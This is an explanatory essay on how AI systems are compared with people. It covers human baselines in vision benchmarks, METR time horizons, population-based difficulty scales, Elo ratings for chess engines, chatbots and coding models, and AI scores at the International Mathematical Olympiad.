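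Accuracy on the full set was 14 points higher in the best condition than in the worst, and 24 points higher on RealWorldQA, one of the ten benchmarks. Reading the question first raised accuracy by 5.2 points when people could take their time, but by only 1.8 when they had 80 milliseconds, presumably because knowing what to look for is little use without time to look. The last column comes from different people and only four of the benchmarks, but shows the same pattern.

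Kang and colleagues gave the same 960 items to 20 models. Thirteen of them beat the people who had glimpsed the picture, but only six beat the people who had read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. So whether the other seven were above human level depended on how the people were tested, which most benchmark reports leave out. But Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the 20, got 93.5 per cent and beat people in all four conditions, and the weakest models lost in all four.

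Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as the standard, since a model also gets the question together with the picture. That seems the best of the four, but it probably still underrates people. Nobody could zoom in, and the largest pictures were 6.7 inches wide. The benchmark V\* asks about small details in large photographs, and its creators reported human accuracy of 98.95 per cent. In guided search, people got 60.6 per cent on the V\* items, although they had only two answers to choose between. The comparison is rough, because the published figure covers the whole benchmark in its original format, but a gap of 38 points suggests that many of the details were too small to see. When people could keep the picture on the screen as long as they wanted, they typically looked for only two or three seconds. With a large prize for each correct answer, they would probably have looked for longer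 and done better.

The conditions also affected which questions people got wrong, and Kang and colleagues compared those mistakes with the models'. Six of the models process the picture separately from the question. Their mistakes overlapped most with those of people who had only glimpsed the picture, though low accuracy alone would explain most of that overlap. The more accurate models, which process the picture and the question together, shared more mistakes with people who had taken their time. Even the largest overlap was modest, so it is weak evidence about how the models work.

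Most benchmark reports don't give readers enough information to make such distinctions. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human baseline, and another 28 mentioned one without giving the number of people tested. Only one report stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Of the 47 reports that gave a human score, 40 put it above 70 per cent. The people who ran those tests may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, and some only wanted to show that their questions had answers. But a reader who sees a human score of 95 per cent next to a model's 90 can't tell how the people were tested.

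### A representative sample of educated adults

One remedy is to agree in advance on which people to compare AI with. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed a way to do this in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They want to measure how close AI systems are to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which they define roughly as having all the cognitive abilities people have. They divide these abilities into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would test an AI system on several unpublished tasks for each faculty, and give a large sample of people the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. For each faculty, they would then report the percentage of the sample that the system outperformed.

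The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. This is a compromise, because Burnell and colleagues want to cover the full range of human ability but also to know how a system would cope with real work, which often draws on things people learn at school. The protocol would prevent most of the trouble with the bar exam, because everyone would use the same reference group and know what it was.

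The result would still be a norm-referenced score, so it would depend on which group was chosen. This group leaves out a large share of the world's adults, and a sample of educated Americans would probably give different percentiles from a sample of educated Indonesians. The more serious weakness is that a high percentile doesn't establish expert ability. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a doctor, so a system could outscore 99 per cent of the sample on medical knowledge and still score lower than nearly every doctor. Percentiles also stop rising once a system has outscored everyone, which happened long ago on some tasks.

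Even a larger sample would usually miss people with very rare abilities. If one adult in 10,000 has an ability, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 adults includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10 per cent. In the other 90 per cent of samples, a system could come first without having the ability. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample covers the whole human range, and ask for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a 99th-percentile result. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Their sample is a good choice for testing whether a system can do what most educated adults can do, but testing whether it can replace a specialist requires a sample of specialists.

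### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long people take to complete them, instead of ranking AI systems against people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced this method, argues that benchmark designers often choose tasks that current models are bad at, which biases the comparison with people, and that new models soon score so high that the benchmark stops being informative. METR chose working time because a unit that stays the same across sets of tasks would avoid both problems.

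METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years' experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent, which is a model with tools and a program that lets it work in many steps, then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

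log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, and α and β are numbers fitted to that agent. The agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the value of t at which p = ½. The left side is then zero, so t = 2^(α/β). If α were 4.2 and β were 0.6, the horizon would be 2^7 = 128 minutes. For an 80 per cent chance of success, the same agent's horizon would be only about 26 minutes.

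The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

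Horizons have grown very fast since GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes. In November 2026 METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing an account in The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

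These figures depend heavily on whom METR timed, and on whether it timed anyone. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in the earlier set lacked usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The problem was worst for long tasks. When METR (2026) introduced that set, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hiring several engineers to spend weeks on a task that some of them will fail is expensive. The human baseline is therefore weakest for the tasks that now matter most.

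In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. METR also averages only the successful human attempts. People who give up would often have needed longer than those who finished, so the tasks are probably longer than their official times. Counting the failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling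 time too.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for machines. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and compared this with the human times. Longer tasks were generally harder, but difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They object to how people read the chart but don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

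The people METR times are also new to the task, more like a freelancer on her first day than an engineer who has worked on the same program for years. METR thinks its times overstate how long an expert would need in her own job. This may partly explain why Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found such short horizons in figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, horizons extrapolated from METR's were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences between people seem too small to explain a gap that large, if a factor of 2.3 is typical. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a different index into METR's units. Much of the rest probably comes from differences between the tasks. METR's earlier tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, and METR has found that agents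 do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result.

Some of the new tasks in the November update call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America also reported. A horizon of a working week is impressive progress over earlier machines, but as a claim about human level, it covers only well-specified technical tasks, compared with skilled people who have never seen the project before.

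### A scale based on the whole world's population

Romero and colleagues propose the most ambitious of these repairs, which is to use everybody. They would give each question a level

L = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly, and B is a base that sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. Take B = 10 and a question that one person in 1,000 can answer. Then p = 0.001 = 10^−3, so L = 3. A question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that everybody can answer is at level 0. (For part of their work they use a variant, L = log_B(√B / p), which adds half a level and would put the same question at 3.5.)

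Romero and colleagues' scale puts the best person in 1,000 and the best in a million three levels apart, although both are in the top 1 per cent on a percentile scale. They also want separate scales for different abilities, so that a system can be at level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in planning. They compare the world population to the average foot, which people can choose as a unit of length and then use to measure tables. Researchers could likewise use the world population to set the scale, then place any group of people or any machine on it.

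Nobody has given a test to a random sample of humanity, so p has to be estimated. Romero and colleagues start from tests with published results, such as PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. One PISA question gives a formula that links the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and asks for his walking speed. Nineteen per cent of the pupils got it right. The researchers give a language model the question, that percentage and a description of the pupils. They then instruct it to estimate p, the share of people worldwide who would succeed under similar conditions, taking into account age, schooling, forgetting, health and cognitive decline. An estimate of 10 per cent would put the question at level 1. They used such prompts with five language models, in 27 wordings each, to see whether the phrasing mattered.

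They also needed a base, B, for each ability. A language model had already graded each question's demands from 0 to 5 using published rules. If the rules were right and B were 10 for every ability, success would become ten times rarer with each level. But the fitted base was about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a competent person needs for the task, and about 1.6 for verbal comprehension and expression. At those values, roughly one person in 33,000 would succeed on a level-3 question on the first scale, and about one in four on the second. The calibration is meant to correct such mismatches, but some of the fits are poor. For social cognition the slope even came out negative, probably because there were too few hard questions.

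Romero and colleagues could check the language models' estimates only where they already knew the answer. They gave the models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger people or one country's pupils, and asked for the rate in the full sample. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the models' estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroups' own rates were off by about 7, so the models' adjustments helped. On TIMSS, a school test in mathematics and science, the models' estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, while each country's own rate was off by about 13. The countries' rates also ranked the questions more accurately than the models' estimates did, so using a country's rate unadjusted would have worked at least as well.

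The models' estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.59 in one cluster of countries, which included the United States, England and Australia, but at about 0.02, hardly better than guessing, in another that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge this Western bias, which is a serious problem for a scale that is supposed to represent everyone, since most people live in countries that the models may know less well. Kang and colleagues asked 12 vision-language models to predict what a person would answer after an 80-millisecond glimpse, or in one of the other conditions. This did not bring the models' answers any closer to those people had given in that condition, and the models' accuracy varied by at most 3 points across conditions, while people's had varied by 14. That task was different from estimating a percentage, but the result makes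 it harder to trust a language model as a substitute for asking people.

The estimates are also likely to be weakest at the highest levels. School tests rarely include questions that only one pupil in 1,000 can answer, so there is little human data to anchor levels 3 and above, which are the ones that matter for today's best systems. The world's population also includes small children and people with dementia, so a machine can look superhuman more easily than it would if compared with healthy adults.

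Even with perfect estimates, the scale would measure how rare a correct answer is, and an answer can be rare without being hard. Perhaps one person in 10,000 can name the main shopping street in Reykjavik. If B were 10, that would put the question at level 4 for knowledge, alongside medical questions that only a few specialists can answer. Most children in Reykjavik know the street because they have walked down it, and a language model can pick up the name from a travel guide.

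## Do Elo ratings mean the same for machines and people?

Romero and colleagues had to guess how the whole world would do on a test. In games, we can put people and machines on one scale more directly, by letting them play and calculating ratings from the results. Chess federations have rated players this way since the 1960s, using a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. Chess programs, Go programs, chatbots and language models that write code now have Elo ratings too, but these may not be comparable with a person's.

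An *Elo rating* is a number estimated from game results and used to predict the score between two players in the same pool. A *player pool* is the set of players whose games against one another determine their ratings. Most mistaken comparisons between machines and people come from forgetting which pool a rating belongs to.

### Where the number comes from

Suppose every player has a strength, q, and the odds that one beats another are the ratio of their strengths. If Anna wins three games for each one she loses to Ben, and Ben does the same against Carla, Anna should win nine for each one she loses to Carla. Strengths multiplied in this way soon become unwieldy, so the rating is a logarithm, R = 400 log₁₀ q. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Player A's expected score against player B is then

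E = q_A / (q_A + q_B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The 400 is a convention that makes a lead of 400 points equal to odds of ten to one.

| Lead in rating points | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 596 | 97% |
| 770 | 98.8% |

After each game, the system moves a player's rating towards her result:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E),

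where S is her actual score and K sets how fast ratings change. Take K = 20 and a woman rated 1500 who plays someone rated 1700. Her expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5) = 0.24. If she wins, she gains 20 × 0.76 = 15.2 points and her opponent loses as many. If she loses, she drops 4.8. Should she go on winning 24 per cent of such games and losing the rest, her gains and losses cancel out and her rating stays near 1500. A rating is stable when it predicts the player's results correctly.

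These formulas use only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction or update. A rating of 2800 means nothing until we know the other players' ratings. If two pools of players never play each other, we could add 1,000 points to every rating in one pool without contradicting any game result.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has tested chess programs against one another since the 1980s, has had to choose this constant by hand. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it lowered all the ratings on its list several times to match human ratings. The cuts, which did not reflect weaker play by the programs, were 49 points in 1985, about 70 in 1989 and 100 in 2000, when the top programs seemed overrated compared with people.

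### One chess network with two ratings

A chess program from Google DeepMind shows how far two pools can differ. Chess programs, or *engines*, normally search through huge numbers of possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a program could play without looking ahead. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, a free chess site, and used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network to predict these estimates. In a game, the network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

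In fast games on Lichess, the same network earned a rating of 2895 when it played only people and 2299 when it played only bots. If two players in one pool had these ratings, the stronger would be expected to score about 97 points from 100 games (1 / (1 + 10^(−596/400)) ≈ 0.97).

Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. First, people tend to resign hopeless positions, while bots play on, which hurts this network because it is bad at finishing games. It is given only the current position, so when several moves look certain to win, it may switch between plans and allow a draw. Second, most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two sets of ratings may have diverged. Third, a chess master who looked at the network's games noticed that it occasionally makes tactical mistakes, which bots probably punish more severely than people do.

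If the rating pools have merely drifted apart, we can add about 600 points to every bot's rating and compare it with people's. If bots punish tactical slips harder than people do, the correction will differ from one program to the next. The network's trouble with finishing games probably explains less than it might, because the researchers had added a workaround. When the network's five best moves all looked more than 99 per cent certain to win, and Stockfish agreed, the program played the move Stockfish had found by search. The researchers tested only their largest network against people, so we can't separate the other two explanations.

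Another of their results suggests that adding a constant wouldn't be enough. They also ran a tournament among programs, with 400 games for each pair. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with search, was rated 2858, and a version of Stockfish limited to 50 milliseconds per legal move was rated 2711. Against the bots on Lichess, Stockfish was ahead, 2713 to 2620. The tournament ratings imply that Leela would score about 70 per cent against Stockfish, while the Lichess ratings imply 37 per cent. Adding a constant can't reverse the order of two ratings, though some of the difference may be noise, since the Lichess figures come without margins of error.

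Ruoss and colleagues call 2895 grandmaster level, and limit the claim to play against people. That seems fair, although the number is not on the scale that chess federations use. The international federation, FIDE, requires a rating of 2500 on its own list for the grandmaster title. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) report in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that Lichess keeps separate ratings for each speed of play and uses a descendant of Elo's system, with a mean of 1525. Many people but very few engines have both a FIDE and a Lichess rating, so a rough conversion is at least possible for people.

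### Stockfish and Magnus Carlsen

On 19 April 2026 Stockfish had a rating of 3652 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), where volunteers play engines against each other. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) quotes this figure in the same sentence as the searchless network's 2895. The paper labels each scale correctly, but someone reading quickly could easily subtract one rating from the other. People more often subtract Magnus Carlsen's peak FIDE rating of 2882, the highest any person has reached. The difference is 770 points, which implies that Carlsen would score 1.2 per cent against Stockfish, or about one draw in 43 games.

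Stockfish earned its 3652 against other engines and Carlsen earned his 2882 against other people, so the 770-point gap isn't based on games between engines and people. It depends on where CCRL's testers happened to set the overall level of their ratings. The gap may still be close to the truth, and it may even understate Stockfish's advantage.

A point on an engine rating list may also not equal a point on a human one. In May 2000, Ratko Tomic argued on a computer chess forum that lowering every rating on the Swedish list by the same amount would not make it agree with human ratings (Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*). He thought the top programs were rated too high compared with people, and the bottom ones too low, because the programs had essentially the same main strengths, such as short-range tactics and prepared openings. Suppose one engine searches a move further ahead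 than another but is otherwise the same. Its search covers everything the other's does and a bit more, so it wins steadily when the two play each other. Against a person who aims for slow positions, the extra move might seldom matter, and the two engines would score about equally well.

The size of a point differs even between lists that test only engines. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on several engines, compared CCRL with a similar list called CEGT (Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*). Ratings on the two lists are about the same at around 3500, but for engines as strong as a good amateur, CCRL's are perhaps 200 to 250 points higher. Kaufman attributes this gap to the different programs the testers use to turn results into ratings, which would mean that the choice of program alone could change an engine's rating by 200 points.

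An engine and a person with the same rating may also play very differently. Chess sites make weaker opponents for beginners by limiting how far an engine searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested which of 15 versions of Stockfish, weakened in this way, best predicted the moves of people at various levels. The strongest versions did best for almost everyone, including fairly weak players, which suggests that a weakened engine may lose as often as a weak person but doesn't make the same mistakes.

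### Draws and circles

Draws make the gaps between strong chess players look small. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported 100-game matches played by DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that had learned by playing against itself. At chess, it won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 64 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 400 log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or 100 rating points. At shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with few draws, it won 90 games against the champion program Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8. That score of 91 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 400 points, four times its lead over Stockfish, even though it lost games only to Elmo.

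Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, the best engines will draw more and more of their games as they approach perfection, and their ratings will bunch together. However much work it took to achieve, a record of two wins and 98 draws in 100 games puts an engine only 7 Elo points ahead of its opponent.

The rating gap between two chess engines depends partly on the opening moves testers choose. Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, explained in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024) that CCRL starts games from balanced openings. The top engines often draw from these positions, so their ratings are close together. Another list uses openings that strongly favour one side, which produces more decisive games and can place the same two engines further apart.

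Results that go round in a circle are a bigger problem for a single ranking. Elo's formula assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. If three programs play like rock, paper and scissors, each always beating one of the others and losing to the third, all three score 50 per cent overall and get the same rating. The formula then predicts an even chance in every game, although every result is certain. Real players are rarely this extreme, but KataGo beats the best Go professionals, and the program that beat KataGo lost to a novice. A rating averages over the opponents in the pool, and KataGo's high rating came from opponents who didn't know the trick.

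### Programming contests

Language models that write code are rated only against people, which avoids one fault of the engine lists. On Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests, competitors write programs to solve a set of problems, and the site runs the programs on hidden tests. According to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026), a rating of 1600 puts someone in the top 11 per cent of active participants and 2400 in the top 1 per cent.

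Most published ratings of models don't come from taking part in these contests. Researchers give the model the problems from past contests, work out where it would have finished, and look for the rating that fits. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, write the calculation as

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400)),

where m is the model's rank, r_i is the rating of human competitor i, and r is the rating to be found. Each term is the chance that one person finishes ahead of the model, so the sum is the number of people who should finish ahead. If 1,000 people rated 1500 took part and 100 of them finished ahead of the model, each term would have to be 0.1. That gives r = 1500 + 400 log₁₀ 9, or about 1880.

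*CodeElo* (2025), a benchmark that uses this method, describes its ratings as directly comparable between humans and models. *Solvita* (2026) more cautiously describes its figure as an estimate for particular contests, not an official Codeforces rating. This caution is sensible because the estimate depends on several choices about how to work out where a model would have finished.

Anyone rating a model must choose how to count its speed. People earn more points by solving a problem sooner, but a model can work on every problem at once, as fast as its owner's computers allow. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) ignored the speed of OpenAI's model o3. For each problem o3 solved, the paper gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed submissions.

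Retries are harder to compare fairly. OpenAI allowed o3 ten submissions per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed the full tests. People can resubmit too, but during a contest they see only the results of preliminary tests. o3 also wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them to choose the ten. On one problem, only 12 of the 1,162 were correct, and the system failed eight times before it passed. Ten programs picked at random for that problem would have included a correct one about 10% of the time.

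An earlier OpenAI model, o1-ioi, gained 407 rating points purely from better selection among the programs it had already written. Its rating was 1807 without any special selection. Rejecting programs that failed the public examples raised it to 2092, and a full selection strategy raised it to 2214.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a stricter rule in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the evaluators drew ten of these at random and submitted them in random order. The order matters because each failure before the first success lowers the score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives the average number of such failures as (N − k) / (k + 1), for N submissions of which k are correct. With ten submissions and one correct program, the average is 4.5 failures, whereas a model that could identify the correct program would submit it first and have none.

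Zheng and colleagues measured how much these choices matter by testing five models on contests from 2025. In the most extreme case, Qwen3's rating on one contest was 394 points higher if it submitted its correct programs first rather than last. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average effect of submission order was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. The choice of contest made a bigger difference. DeepSeek v3.1 had a rating of 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4, which is meant for beginners. If Elo's assumptions held, a player's rating would be about the same whichever opponents they faced. The same model can also do much better on one run than on another. MiniMax-M2 took the same eight contests three times, and its average rating was 1832, then 1503, then 1483.

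These figures probably exaggerate the problem for careful evaluations. Zheng and colleagues used only two contests per division and assumed the worst order, except when they tested the order itself. People also have bad contests, and official ratings average over many. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports a model that performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, and the model's final rating averages 51 rounds. Still, Zheng and colleagues report that one version of DeepSeek-R1 had a published rating of 2029 and later one of 1530, so a lead of 100 or 200 points between models tested by different companies means very little.

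The latest ratings are far above these. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company's largest model, V4-Pro, averaged 3206 over 14 contests from Codeforces' hardest division, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 3168. DeepSeek ranked it 23rd among the site's human competitors. A Codeforces post by dhuamanilu (2026) gives 3455 for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in February. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported 3471 for a smaller DeepSeek model on the company's internal benchmark. It also listed V4-Pro at 3348, 142 points more than before, so either the model or the test had changed. The site's best human competitors have reached ratings of around 4000.

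A second method infers the rating from the difficulty of the problems. Codeforces gives each problem a rating d, chosen so that a competitor rated d has an even chance of solving it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) records which problems a model solves and finds the rating that makes this pattern most likely, so there is no need to invent a finishing time. However, if a model solves every problem, no finite rating fits best, because a higher rating always makes a perfect result more likely. Researchers therefore have to assume in advance which ratings are likely. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) assumes a bell curve centred on 3100, close to the published rating of the model it tested, with a standard deviation of 500. This is reasonable, but the closer the model comes to a perfect result, the more its rating depends on the assumption and the less on what it solved.

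A live contest produced almost such a result. At the 2026 finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, an OpenAI system competed against the human finalists in an exhibition match. *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the system solved all five problems for 8,300 points, while the best person scored 4,300. This is better evidence that a machine can beat top programmers than any estimated rating, because the system and the finalists worked on the same new problems at the same time. But it is little help in measuring the system's lead in Elo points, because nobody finished ahead of it.

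### Ratings by vote

The best-known ratings of chatbots come from users' votes. On Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched in 2023, a user types a request and two anonymous models answer. The user votes for the better answer, and the site treats the vote as the result of a game. The mathematics is essentially the same as in chess, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the votes against its rival.

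In this system, people vote but only models are rated, so a rating of 1500 can't be above or below human level, and it can't be compared with a chess player's 1500. Winning also depends on voters' preferences, whereas checkmate wins a chess game whether or not anyone likes the player's style. Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer, friendlier or better laid out, and they may not notice that it is wrong.

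Easy requests narrow the gaps between these ratings, much as draws do in chess. Suppose two models answer 80 per cent of requests equally well, so votes on those split evenly, and one model is clearly better on the rest. That model will get 40 + 20 = 60 per cent of the votes, which gives it a lead of only 70 points. Someone who mostly asks hard questions would find a much larger difference between the two models.

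Companies' reports now list Elo ratings from separate pools side by side. *DeepSeek-V4* gives DeepSeek's largest model 3206 on Codeforces and 1554 on GDPval-AA, an Elo scale for professional tasks, in the same table. Because the two ratings come from different pools, the 1,652-point gap between them doesn't mean the model is worse at office work than at programming. Ratings within each pool can be compared. DeepSeek's model was 38 points ahead of GPT-5.4 at programming, which is too little to matter, and 120 points behind it on the professional tasks.

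### Trends, and games that join two pools

Ratings are a good measure of progress within one pool when the testing method stays the same. OpenAI tested several of its models in simulated Codeforces contests. GPT-4o, from May 2024, was rated 808, better than 11 per cent of competitors. Its successor o1 reached 1673, and by February 2025 an early version of o3 had reached 2724, better than 99.8 per cent. Better selection of programs explains part of the rise, but even the largest effects that Zheng and colleagues found would not produce a gain of 1,900 points.

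Chess programs took about 49 years to do the same. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the count in 1957, when a program by Alex Bernstein played at around 800, the level of a beginner. It ends the count in 2006, when Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list and the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning a short match doesn't establish a higher rating. By July 2020 the best program on the list had reached 3558.

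This estimate compares engine ratings with human ratings, which engine lists don't strictly allow, because the Swedish association had matched its list to human ratings by hand. The error is probably tolerable. Programs gained about 45 points a year both before and after 2006, so if the list was 100 points too high, they passed the best players roughly two years later than AI Impacts calculated. The starting point is less certain, because AI Impacts could find no source for the rating of 800. Either way, programs took decades to get from the starting point to the level of the best players. The list isn't precise enough to show whether a particular engine was better than Kasparov in a particular year.

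Games between engines and people could show how the two rating scales compare. Suppose an engine rated 2600 on its own list plays 100 games against people with an average FIDE rating of 2400, and scores 64 points. That puts it 100 points above them, at 2500 on the human scale, so the engine list is 100 points too high at that level. The testers could repeat this with a weaker and a stronger engine. If the error is 100 points each time, they can subtract 100 from every rating on the engine list. If the error changes with the level, as Tomic would expect, they also have to stretch or shrink the scale.

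A forum thread, *The Stockfish ELO problem*, describes a rating list whose maker anchored it to slow games between people and computers. These include games by Rebel, a program whose author was able to test it against Viswanathan Anand, a future world champion. Such games are most informative when each side wins some of them. If Carlsen can expect only one draw in 43 games against Stockfish, a 100-game match would probably contain only two or three draws, and one more or fewer would change the estimated rating gap by dozens of points. Testers could instead have people play an older engine that they sometimes beat, then use games between engines to compare it with stronger ones. But according to Tomic, games between engines exaggerate the differences.

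## When have a machine and a person taken the same test?

A machine and a person can answer the same exam questions and have the same examiners mark them, which seems to avoid the problem of separate player pools. AI companies have tried hardest to do this at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading maths contest for school pupils. But candidates who answer the same questions can still have different amounts of time, help, equipment and attempts.

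### How points become medals

Each country sends up to six pupils to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. They work alone, and the IMO's *Regulations* (2025) allow them pens, rulers and compasses, but no books or calculators. Each solution is a written proof and earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect paper scores 42. A correct answer without a proof earns at most one point, according to the research organisation Epoch AI.

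The medal thresholds change every year. After the marking, a jury of team leaders sets them so that about half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Gold should therefore go to about one contestant in twelve. IMO's *Results* lists gold thresholds of 24 points for 2021, 29 for 2024 and 35 for 2025. Ties can upset the proportions. In 2025, 46 contestants had exactly 35 points, so the jury had to give gold to all of them or none, and 72 of the 630 contestants won it.

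An olympiad medal is therefore norm-referenced, like GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam. A score of 28 would have won gold in 2021, missed gold by one point in 2024 and just reached the silver cutoff in 2025.

### From 28 points to 42

Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People first translated the problems into formal languages by hand. AlphaProof then solved three of them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and a separate system solved the geometry problem. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* recounts that one solution took minutes and others took up to three days. The problems AlphaProof solved included problem 6, which almost no student solved.

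A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used a language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Each model solved five problems, for 35 points. According to a company statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and three former medallists marked each proof. Google's model also kept to the time limit, and IMO markers graded its work. Dawn (2025) reported that Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, had confirmed the Google model's score.

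Not everyone accepts that this made the result official. *IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about the event, calls such claims "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few individual markers is very different from going through channels that all the officials endorse. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes Dolinar himself as saying that the IMO could not validate the methods, including how much compute the companies had used and whether people had helped.

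In July 2026, two Chinese AI systems, RedNote's dots-note-3.0 and Huawei's Celia, achieved the maximum score of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in Shanghai, as did 7 of the 666 students, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Gold required 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit within a time limit. RedNote said it had allowed no human intervention and had sent its solutions to the organisers for grading. Its model is the lightest in a family of three, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

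Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and all four scored 42. Weak models can still do badly on the contest, but it can no longer distinguish the best ones from each other. Eight days after the second paper, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 listed the 2026 olympiad among dozens of routine capability tests.

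### The team leader who changes the rules

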